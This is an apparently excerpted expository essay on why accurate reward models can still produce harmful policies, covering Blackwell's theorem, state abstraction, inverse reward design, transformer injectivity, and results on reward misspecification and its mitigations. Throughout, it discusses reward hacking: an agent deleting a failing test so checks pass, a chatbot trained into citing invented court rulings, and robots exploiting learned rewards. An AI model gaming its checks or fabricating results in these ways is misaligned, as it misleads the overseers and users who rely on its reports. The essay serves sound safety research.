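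Blackwell compared this with a condition that doesn't mention decisions. An experiment is *sufficient* for a second one if someone who has only the first one's result can simulate the second, using randomness if needed, with the right probabilities whatever the truth is. He proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative. In 1951 he could prove the converse only when there are two possible truths. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with proving it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and proves it without that restriction.

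Anyone who sees a whole case can compute its features φ, so the features can never lead to better decisions than the whole case, provided the decision-maker makes the best use of both. If φ merges cases, the whole case can't always be recovered from the features. For example, someone who knows only that the tests passed can't tell whether the agent made a repair or a deletion. By Blackwell's theorem, the features must then be worse than the whole case for at least one decision problem. Two such problems are choosing whether to accept or reject the change and guessing what the agent did. But the features are as good as the whole case for predicting whether an automatic check will let the change through.

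A representation that is adequate for every possible decision must therefore keep every distinction between cases. But as Huang points out, adequacy for a particular decision depends on the losses and on the probabilities of the cases, so a representation can discard a great deal and still be adequate for one task in one environment.

### Sufficient for the task but not for safety

Reinforcement learning researchers study the same question as state abstraction, which groups the states of a task and treats each group as one state. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that one can interpret a neural network's internal features as a state abstraction and the later layers as a value function built on it. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Jong and Stone's policy irrelevance criterion, under which states may share a group if they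 have the same optimal action. This criterion is close to the condition for a zero gap, but it isn't enough for tasks with several steps.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compare five kinds of abstraction. From the strictest to the loosest, they preserve

- the rewards and transition probabilities of single steps;
- the value of every action under every policy;
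- the value of every action when the agent acts optimally afterwards;
- the best action and its value;
- the best action only.

With any of the first four, the best policy for the grouped states is also optimal for the original task, but with the last it may not be.

In the coding agent example, suppose that once the tests pass, the only thing left to do is submit the work. Submitting is then the best action after either a repair or a deletion, so policy irrelevance allows the two states to share a group. But the state after a repair is worth 1 and the state after a deletion is worth −2, and the agent's earlier choice should depend on this difference. If the merged state has a value of 0.85 and a repair takes effort worth 0.1, repairing appears to be worth 0.75 and deleting 0.85. A gap of zero for decisions made after reading the features therefore doesn't imply a gap of zero for the earlier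 decisions that determine which case occurs, and training a policy on a reward changes those earlier decisions.

Features that are adequate for known tasks may not be adequate for new ones either. Walsh and colleagues propose a cautious method that solves several source tasks and keeps any feature that at least one of them needs. Their demonstration uses a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action keeps three of the variables, preserving the best action and its value keeps two, and preserving only the best action keeps one. Planning in a new grid with that single variable gives a suboptimal policy. They also warn that the method may drop a variable the new task needs if there are few source tasks or the new task is rare. Serious accidents are rare, so the features that reveal them are the most likely to be dropped.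 For example, if no training task involved a deleted test, the method may drop a feature that shows whether the agent deleted one.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models, which predict the consequences of an agent's actions, and distinguishes "task sufficiency" from "safety sufficiency". Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in something the agent must account for to act safely. For example, a robot may lose track of an obstacle hidden from view, predict a clear path and drive into the obstacle. The risk is greater in models that learn only what their task requires. MuZero, which plans by searching through possible moves, predicts rewards, values and policies without reconstructing its observations, so its objective largely determines what information it keeps.

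Training can even favour merging. *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on learning to play games with hidden information, constructs a game in which a world model that collapses important distinctions gets a lower training loss than one that preserves them. The loss penalises prediction errors, but it also includes a KL divergence term that is smaller for the collapsed model. The collapsed model's total loss is at most 0.94, while the other's is about 5.08. *NashDreamer* notes that a similar example could be constructed for DreamerV3, a related system for single agents. These constructions don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. In theory, switching off the part of the loss that shapes the representation prevents the problem.

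### Lava and inverse reward design

Developers can't list every distinction that might matter later, but they can build a system that is cautious about cases its reward wasn't designed for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. But the robot comes across lava. Its perception system was never exposed to lava and gives it a meaningless classification, so the reward for driving over lava is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight in.

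Their remedy is to treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, rather than as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If w is the true reward and w̃ the written one, the probability that Alice writes w̃ is proportional to

e^(β · G),

where G is the true return, by w, of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, and β here measures how reliable Alice is as a designer. The robot combines this with a prior distribution to work out which true rewards are likely. There was no lava in the training environment, so the true reward for lava is multiplied by zero in G. Alice would have written the same reward whether she hated lava or loved it, and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

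Uncertainty about the reward doesn't make the robot more cautious if it maximises the average reward. Suppose it considers −5, 0 and 5 equally likely as the reward for crossing a square of lava, and the detour reduces its reward by 0.4. The average for lava is 0, so the robot would take the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward. Crossing the lava could give −5, so the robot takes the detour.

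Worst-case planning needs a reference point because adding a constant to every feature can change which route has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which has the best average. Of the reference points the researchers tried, the average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which presents a later version of the method, describes such caution as avoiding actions whose possible rewards vary widely.

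The team tested the method on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. When the features included an indicator for lava, the cautious robot avoided it far more often than one that took the written reward literally. It did almost as well when the features were 50 raw measurements of each square and the reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. But all the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The reward then depended only on these labels, and on most maps there was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one lava square as a target.

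The classifier had merged lava with the target, and the robot cannot be uncertain about a difference that its features don't contain. The same applies to the deleted test. A cautious agent has a reason to avoid deletions if its features record them separately and none occurred in training. But if the features record only whether the tests pass, the agent can't distinguish a deletion from an ordinary pass, which is the most familiar and best-tested case.

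The method can handle a broken correlation as long as the features show the break. In another experiment, two sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but at test time some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Alice's reward relied on one sensor. The cautious robot treated a reward based on the other sensor as equally plausible, and went to a target that both sensors detected.

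A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask its designer instead of avoiding it. They also require the set of possible rewards to include something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that this set can differ from the set of rewards the designer chooses from. The designer can therefore write a simple reward while the robot considers more complicated ones, but somebody still has to decide which of these to include.

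### The objection from injectivity

The deleted test is a toy example with a single yes-or-no feature. A modern reward model reads thousands of numbers from inside a large language model, and according to one theorem, these numbers are different for every text. If that is right, each text has its own cell, and the representation merges nothing. Dong and colleagues confirm that the part of a reward model's loss that comes from merging responses is then zero.

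The theorem is from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. It concerns the internal state at the last token, which is also the input to a typical score head. If the initial weights are random and training takes any finite number of gradient steps of ordinary size, then with probability one no two different texts within the length limit produce the same state.

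Nikolaou and colleagues take two different texts and treat the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. They show how to choose weights that separate any two texts, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of being in the set where it is zero, and they prove that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into such a set. Only finitely many texts fit within the length limit, so the result holds for all of them at once.

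In experiments on six models, the team compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no pair in which both texts produced the same internal state. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from its internal states by trying possible tokens one position at a time. It reconstructed 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error.

This result rules out strict merging of different texts in an idealised language model, but the proof does not cover the limited-precision arithmetic that real models use. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions at full precision or when the internal states were rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits, mostly in the deepest layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits instead. The results are compatible because rounding the states directly maps many values to one. Exact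 collisions therefore seem to be a minor problem in practice.

The earlier problem of nearly identical features remains, however. If a linear head has weights w, the scores of two responses A and B satisfy

|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose a repair and a deletion have features only 0.01 apart. To reproduce the true difference of 3 in value, the head needs weights of length at least 300. Every irrelevant change of 0.01 in the same direction would then also move the score by 3. A head with weights of length 10 can separate the two cases by at most 0.1, which is hardly better than merging them.

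It's unclear how common such near-merging is. For the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found in the last layer was 0.62, which is hard to interpret without knowing how large the states are. von Strauss therefore divided distances by the average norm of the states. The distance to the nearest other text stayed fairly stable as texts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, while the distance per differing token fell. This fall does not show that deleting a single line hardly affects the features of a long transcript, because the measurement used randomly chosen pairs of texts. Such pairs presumably differ at most positions, so the distance per differing token would fall with length even if the distances themselves stayed the same. Testing the effect of a deleted line would require pairs that differ only in that line.

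Injectivity also doesn't guarantee that the score head can use the information. A list that gives every text its own random serial number is injective, but a reward model given only the serial numbers learns nothing about texts outside its training data. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the internal states at every position of the text. Recovering the text from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. A typical score head receives only the last state and computes a single weighted sum.

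*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides a way to measure this. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, usable information is how much one variable reveals about another to a predictor from a given family, such as linear functions. Processing an input can't increase the ordinary information it carries, but it can increase the usable information by putting what was already there into a form that a simple predictor can use.

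Suppose some users ask the coding agent to delete an outdated test, while others want all tests kept. Two features record what the user asked for and what the agent did, so each of the four combinations of request and action has different features. Deleting is right if the user asked for it and wrong otherwise. A linear head gives deletion the same bonus or penalty regardless of the request, so it ranks the two responses correctly for one group of users and wrongly for the other. A third feature that records whether the action matched the request would solve the problem without adding any information. Strictly speaking, this is underfitting, and a more flexible head would also solve it. Developers usually train the whole network along with the head, so the network may learn such a feature, but only if the training comparisons depend on it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026),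 which builds on the injectivity theorem, also treats as an open question how the information recoverable from a model's states relates to the information the model uses for its predictions.

The clearest limit of the theorem is that it applies to texts, whereas people's values concern complete outcomes. A language model gives identical texts identical features, however rich those features are. Ruth's laboratory reports can be the same word for word whether the figures are real or invented. If the coding agent's reward model receives only a final message that says all tests pass, a repair and a deletion can produce the same input, and any model, large or small, would merge them. Adding the list of changed files would separate them. But no input can contain what hasn't happened yet, such as whether a repair will fail next month, so the best possible score is an average over what might happen.

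## Why high average accuracy does not guarantee good behaviour

An accuracy figure is an average over the cases on which somebody tested the reward model. A policy trained on the reward then produces cases of its own, in different proportions. The argument that an accurate reward model can still lead to harm has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the features.
2. Some cell contains both acceptable and unacceptable cases.
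3. The policy can produce the unacceptable cases more often than they occurred in the data.
4. Training moves the policy towards those cases, or at least does not stop it from going there.

The first premise is true of every reward model by construction. Whether the second holds depends on the features and on what people value, as in the example of the repaired program and the deleted test. Whether the other two hold depends on the policy, its environment and the training method. Most of the research concerns these last two premises.

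Much of that research applies even when no cells are merged, because a reward model whose features separate two cases can still overrate the worse one if it was rare in the data.

### When two answers get the same score

Suppose a chatbot answers legal questions, and its reward model can't distinguish a real court ruling from an invented one. An answer that cites a ruling scores 0.6 points more than an answer that admits the chatbot knows of none, and the KL penalty has β = 0.1. By the earlier formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of citing a ruling by e^6, or about 400, but doesn't change the odds that a cited ruling is real.

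| Answer | Familiar question, before | Familiar question, after | Obscure question, before | Obscure question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a real ruling | 19% | 94% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Cites an invented ruling | 1% | 5% | 1% | 74% |
| Admits to knowing none | 80% | 1% | 98.9% | 18% |

If most questions are familiar, about 95% of the rulings cited in the data are real, and the reward model looks accurate. But on obscure questions, training raises the share of answers that cite an invented ruling from 1% to 74%. This happens because answers that cited a ruling got a higher reward, and on these questions the original policy was ten times as likely to invent a ruling as to recall a real one. The reward was never higher for an invented ruling than for a real one.

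### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low error in the reward model rules out a bad policy. Let D be the distribution of state–action pairs in the reward model's data. The error is the average difference between the learned and true rewards over D, divided by the true reward's range. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. D is safe for an error ε and a regret L if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads only to policies with regret below L.

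Their first result is reassuring. If D gives every state–action pair a positive probability, then for any L there is an error small enough to guarantee regret below L. It suffices that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · (smallest probability in D) · L,

where R is the true reward and J is a policy's expected return under it. No condition of this kind can be weaker by more than a factor of √2. The difficulty is the smallest probability. The product of 1 − γ and the ratio of ranges is at most 1, so if the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and the acceptable regret is 0.1, the condition requires an average error below 0.00000007. Few tests could measure an error that small.

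The second result sets the allowed error ε in advance. If some policy has regret of at least L, and D gives a total probability of less than ε to all the pairs that policy ever visits, then D is unsafe. This is because a reward model can give those pairs the highest reward that occurs anywhere and match the true reward everywhere else. Its average error is below ε because D gives the altered pairs so little probability. But under this model the bad policy collects the highest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal.

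In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The data may contain many harmful answers in ordinary prose but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model can overrate answers in that style with almost no effect on its error. If there are enough such styles, no choice of data is safe. Suppose the allowed error is 1% and there are 100 styles that don't overlap. At least one style must make up 1% of the data or less, since their shares can't add up to more than 100%. A reward model can overrate that style and stay within the allowed error.

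Unsafe distributions can still exist when training adds a penalty for leaving a reference policy. They have to make the bad cases rarer than before, because the learned reward for those cases must also outweigh the penalty. With the penalty, a small enough error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already the best one under the true reward and the penalty.

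Even with a KL penalty, a reward model with low average error can lead to a bad policy. If the reference policy writes a particular response once in a million times, a policy that always writes it incurs a KL penalty of β · ln(1,000,000), or 1.4 points if β = 0.1. If the reward model wrongly scores this response 3 points above every other, the optimal policy writes it almost every time, yet the average error over the reference policy's responses rises by only a few millionths of a point. Fluri and colleagues prove that data drawn from the reference policy are unsafe for standard RLHF if every prompt has some response that is bad enough and that the reference policy is unlikely enough to write.

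These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe even if no realistic training run would produce it. Fluri therefore calls them "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. The paper also derives an exact safety test for training without a penalty. The test is a set of linear inequalities on D, but computing those inequalities requires the true reward.

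In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, a much simpler error produces a similar mismatch. Suppose the terminal goal is worth 1,000, the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 1,000, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 50 instead of −1. The best policy visits the instrumental goal about once in 1,000 steps, so the average error on its data is about 0.005% of the reward range. But under the learned reward, staying at the instrumental goal earns 50 per step, while a full cycle earns about 1 per step. The trained policy therefore stays there, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward.

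### Accurate rewards and failed robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) provided some of the earliest systematic evidence. The team used three simulated tasks with known true rewards: an arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took a policy trained on the true reward and mixed in random actions at different rates to produce runs of varying quality. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of runs, fitted a reward model to the labels, and trained a new policy on that model.

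| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the fault lay in the reward and not in the training algorithm. In the reaching data, faster rotation of the arm happened to correlate with slightly higher reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun. In the feeding data, most runs approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. Because that distance keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

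In these cases the features separated good behaviour from bad, but the data contained too few runs that would have exposed the mistake. A further feeding experiment removed that distinction from the features by hiding the food from the reward model, while the labels still depended on whether the food reached the mouth. The success rate was 97% when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't, because the robot spilled the food and then brought the spoon to the mouth. A policy that couldn't observe the food either, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed to score the behaviour but not to carry it out.

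Tien and colleagues also tried a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the training data, but performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the network that estimated the penalty. They had chosen tasks that exhibit the problem, so their failure rates don't indicate how common it is. But their work shows that ordinary fitting, without an adversary, can produce the mismatch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, adds that learned rewards can fail when developers reuse them to train new policies from scratch, so good behaviour from one policy is limited evidence about the reward.

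### Attributes left out of the reward

When resources are scarce, optimisation can lead to the bad cases. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, always preferring more of each, and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system moves resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

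| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation raises value at first, then reverses the entire gain. As the reward rises by its last 0.14 points, value falls by 1.86 points. All states with the same revenue and engagement share a cell, whatever their diversity and well-being, so the reward does not distinguish between them. Merging states this way usually gives training no reason to favour one over another, but here every unit of diversity uses resources that could raise the reward, so training drives diversity to its minimum.

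In this example the loss is modest, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their theorem requires that, for every level of value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can have this effect, because each further unit of revenue then adds less value while each further unit of well-being lost removes more.

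The theorem also assumes that the reward never changes and that the robot optimises it completely. If the robot can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, people can choose a reward on the other attributes that rises only when true value rises. People can also keep replacing the reward with one that covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees that true value improves as long as some attributes matter more than others, the robot wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

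### Attributes weighed wrongly

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask whether naming every attribute would solve the problem. In their model, the reward rises with everything the person values, but it may trade one attribute off against another at the wrong rate. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the attributes are bounded, unlimited optimisation of some reward of this kind pushes true value, in the limit, to η or below if and only if some efficient state has a true value of η or less.

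For example, an AI system running a restaurant has to balance the number of meals it serves against customers' satisfaction. Serving the most meals while satisfying nobody is efficient, because satisfaction can rise only if the restaurant serves fewer meals. A reward can therefore increase with both attributes and still be highest for that outcome.

The harm depends on how wrong the trade-offs are. In the recommendation example, a reward that gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of diversity and well-being leads to a true value of 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. A reward that gives them ten times the weight of diversity and well-being leads to a true value of 15.5, below where the system started.

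Two further theorems assume that training guarantees that the reward agrees with human values on nearly all states. The first covers a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect. If the guarantee allows disagreement on even one state, optimising the reward can lead to the worst state. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches and so four settings. The reward agrees with people about three settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. The second theorem covers a continuous world, where no guarantee of near-agreement is strict enough, because one can always add a thin spike to the reward at the worst state.

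This construction resembles that of Fluri and colleagues. Both sets of theorems prove that catastrophic rewards exist but do not show that training is likely to find one. Cross and colleagues call their spiked reward "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural rewards that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

### How much information a safe reward needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that under certain conditions almost any reward leads to catastrophe, not just a specially constructed one. In their model, a designer gives a reward over outcomes to an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the best policy for that reward. They compare a robot with random controls, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot given a random reward, which rearranges the world to suit that reward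 and does much more harm. An outcome is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold V, set between the values of these two cases.

To stay above the threshold on average, the agent's reward must carry at least

(1/p) · KL(V ‖ q) bits

of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. The number q is the average value that results from optimising the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The KL divergence is between two yes-or-no events with probabilities V and q. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome isn't enough, so the reward has to contain a long list of alternatives.

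If V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the reward needs about 4 billion bits of information. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least about 4 billion comparisons to supply all of it that way. Information from other sources, such as ordinary text, would also count towards the total.

The theorem assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. A second version groups outcomes into cells with equal reward, and p becomes the chance of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a cell are either all possible or all impossible. That assumption seems too strong, because an electricity grid can stay on all year in many ways, and a capable agent could presumably manage at least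 one of them in most environments. If p were 0.5, the requirement in the example would drop from 4 billion bits to 8.

The argument is more convincing where the safe outcomes have little in common. It also applies only to a reward that is fixed in advance and depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent works, or limiting the agent's capabilities. They prove that, under a mild condition, weakly optimising even a reward with very little information can do better than the harmless baseline.

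### Errors that do no harm

Most of these results assume that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. In practice, developers train language models with policy gradient methods, which sample responses and raise the probability of those that score above the current average. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful with these methods.

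A response that scores below the initial average generally doesn't gain probability, so it rarely matters exactly how low its score is. Errors also matter little when the initial policy hardly ever writes the response, because the response's direct effect on each update is proportional to its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the wrong reward for a time T gives nearly the same policy as training on the right one, within a distance ε, if the misjudged responses have a total initial probability of at most

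2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B is the length of the longest feature vector.

This helps explain why real training often goes better than the worst case. The one-in-a-million response with the inflated score dominates the optimal policy, but a short training run may never get near that policy. But the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. With B = 1, extending T from 1 to 2 makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller.

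An error in the reward can also speed up training. Suppose the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the initial policy writes the mediocre one much more often than the best. Under the correct reward, the policy first learns to write the mediocre response, and training stalls there. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy learns to write the best one without that delay. The error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start.

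The team saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints on its answers. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both. In the same way, a middling score for a bad response can be harmful if the policy writes that response often.

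The proofs cover a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy with fixed features. In the experiments with full language models, ranking accuracy usually predicted the results of training better when it ignored errors that were probably harmless, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Staying close to known behaviour

A developer can also limit how far the policy moves. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy whose behaviour people already know. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. For any new policy that never does anything the base policy never does,

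true gain ≥ (1/r) · [learned gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of its own reward. The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is calculated by dividing each state-action pair's frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy, averaging this ratio over the pairs the new policy produces, and subtracting 1.

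Suppose r is 0.9. If the learned reward rises by 1 standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.63. If the learned reward rises by 2 standard deviations but χ² is 25, the bound is −0.2, so the true reward may fall.

The bound allows for both merged cells and rare errors, because a reward can have either and still correlate well with the true one. It also suggests penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. A policy that always writes a response the base policy writes one time in a million has a KL divergence of only 13.8 from the base policy, but a χ² divergence of 999,999.

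For systems that act over many steps, the penalty should cover both the states a policy reaches and the actions it chooses. In a simulation of insulin treatment, for example, a hand-written reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Slightly reducing each dose changed the actions very little, but it took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

| Training in the insulin simulation | True reward (thousands) |
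|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Hand-written reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Hand-written reward, χ² penalty on actions only | −74.8 |
| Hand-written reward, χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

For a chatbot that gives single replies, the two kinds of penalty are the same. In this setting, with a larger reward model used in place of the true reward, training without a penalty reduced the score from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.9.

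The guarantee compares the new policy only with the base policy, so it offers little protection if the base policy already does harm. The guarantee also depends on r, but a developer can measure only the reward model's correlation with evaluators' judgements, not its correlation with what they value.

Early stopping is another way to limit optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably halts training before the true reward starts to fall, and bounds the regret that remains. In the recommendation example, training should stop when all four attributes equal 5. A developer cannot find this point from the reward being optimised alone, because that reward keeps rising, from 10 to 14.14. They also need information about how far it may be from the true reward.

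Developers can therefore partly control whether training reaches the harmful cases. A reward that would be dangerous under strong optimisation can be safe under weak optimisation that stays near a well-understood policy. But the system then also fails to learn good behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows.

### A policy need not pursue its reward

Training only selects behaviour that earned reward in the situations it covered, so a trained policy may not pursue the reward it was trained on, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the agent must collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, because both goals earn the same reward as long as the coin stays there.

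The reward in CoinRun was correct, and Tien and colleagues note that training can fail in this way even with a perfect reward. A correct reward model therefore doesn't determine what goals a policy has. A flawed reward model also doesn't guarantee that the policy will exploit the flaw. Developers often stop training early and deploy the system with fixed parameters. The deployed system doesn't explicitly optimise any reward, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when it would behave as if it did. After verifying the reward model, developers would still have to test the policy in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions.

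## Whether richer features solve the problem

Keeping more features can help a reward model distinguish cases that differ in value. For one person making one decision, the extra features can't widen the information gap, because the person can ignore them. But a reward model has to turn many people's judgements into a single score, and Dong and colleagues show that richer features can expose disagreements that no single score can represent.

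### A cycle that no score can fit

Their example has three responses and two yes-or-no features, say brevity and friendliness. Response A is brief and formal, B is long and friendly, and C is brief and friendly. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

This loop can arise even when every labeler is consistent. If a third of the labelers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result that, for general preferences, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of labelers grows.

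If the representation records only brevity, A and C fall in the same cell and get the same score. Recording friendliness as well separates all three answers, but then no scores can fit the preferences exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer preferred two-thirds of the time must score ln 2, or about 0.69, above the other. A must therefore score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. Together, these gaps would put A about 2.08 above itself.

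To measure the two problems, Dong and colleagues start from the excess loss, which is the reward model's average loss minus the loss of a model that knows exactly what share of people prefer each response. They prove that

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p_φ) + average KL(p_φ ‖ σ(Δr)).

Here p is the true share for a pair of responses, p_φ is the average of p over all pairs to which φ gives the same features as this one, and Δr is the difference in score. The first term, the embedding loss, measures what the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single score. Drawing pairs at random from the three answers and fitting the best possible reward gives the following figures.

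| Features kept | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Brevity and friendliness | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

With brevity alone, the agreement cost is zero because the disagreements average out. Two thirds of people prefer A to B but only one third prefer C to B, so the cell containing A and C ties with B. Adding the second feature removes the embedding loss but introduces an agreement cost of the same size. In both rows, the best reward gives all three answers the same score.

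### The lower bound and the experiments

For a representation with d features and any margin δ between 0 and ½, Dong and colleagues prove that

excess loss ≥ 2e_d + ½ · ℓ_δ² · P_d.

The quantity e_d is the average squared difference between p and p_φ. P_d is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every preference, as seen through the features, is at least δ from an even split. Each cycle has weight p_φ(1 − p_φ), taken from its most lopsided pair. The factor ℓ_δ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)) is the score gap corresponding to a preference of ½ + δ. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than p_φ.

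Merging responses that people judge differently and cycles among the responses it can separate each cause a reward model to lose at least a certain amount. In the example, with δ = 1/6, the lower bound on the loss is 0.037 when brevity is the only feature and 0.012 with both features.

If each richer representation keeps every distinction the poorer one made, e_d can't rise as features are added, and Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on P_d that can't fall. They conclude that the best number of features depends on the dataset, and that both very small and very large representations can be suboptimal. This seems too strong for an ideal score head, because any reward available on the poorer features is still available on the richer ones. The lowest achievable excess loss therefore can't rise, even though the share of it that comes from disagreement rises.

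The team tested the decomposition on simulated labelers with cyclic preferences, joke ratings (the Jester dataset), sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). As the representation grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size. With an ideal fit, the total would not rise beyond that size, so the rise for fitted rewards probably reflects imperfect fitting. This argument doesn't apply to the tests of direct preference optimization, which used a fixed policy without refitting it.

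Training the features and the reward together doesn't reliably find the best balance either. Dong and colleagues analyse a procedure that fits a reward, makes high-scoring responses more common in the data, and repeats. Neither part of the bound necessarily falls from one round to the next, and the procedure can stop changing only when all the remaining responses have the same score. In their simulation, the excess loss grew over ten rounds. The procedure lacks the usual KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference policy.

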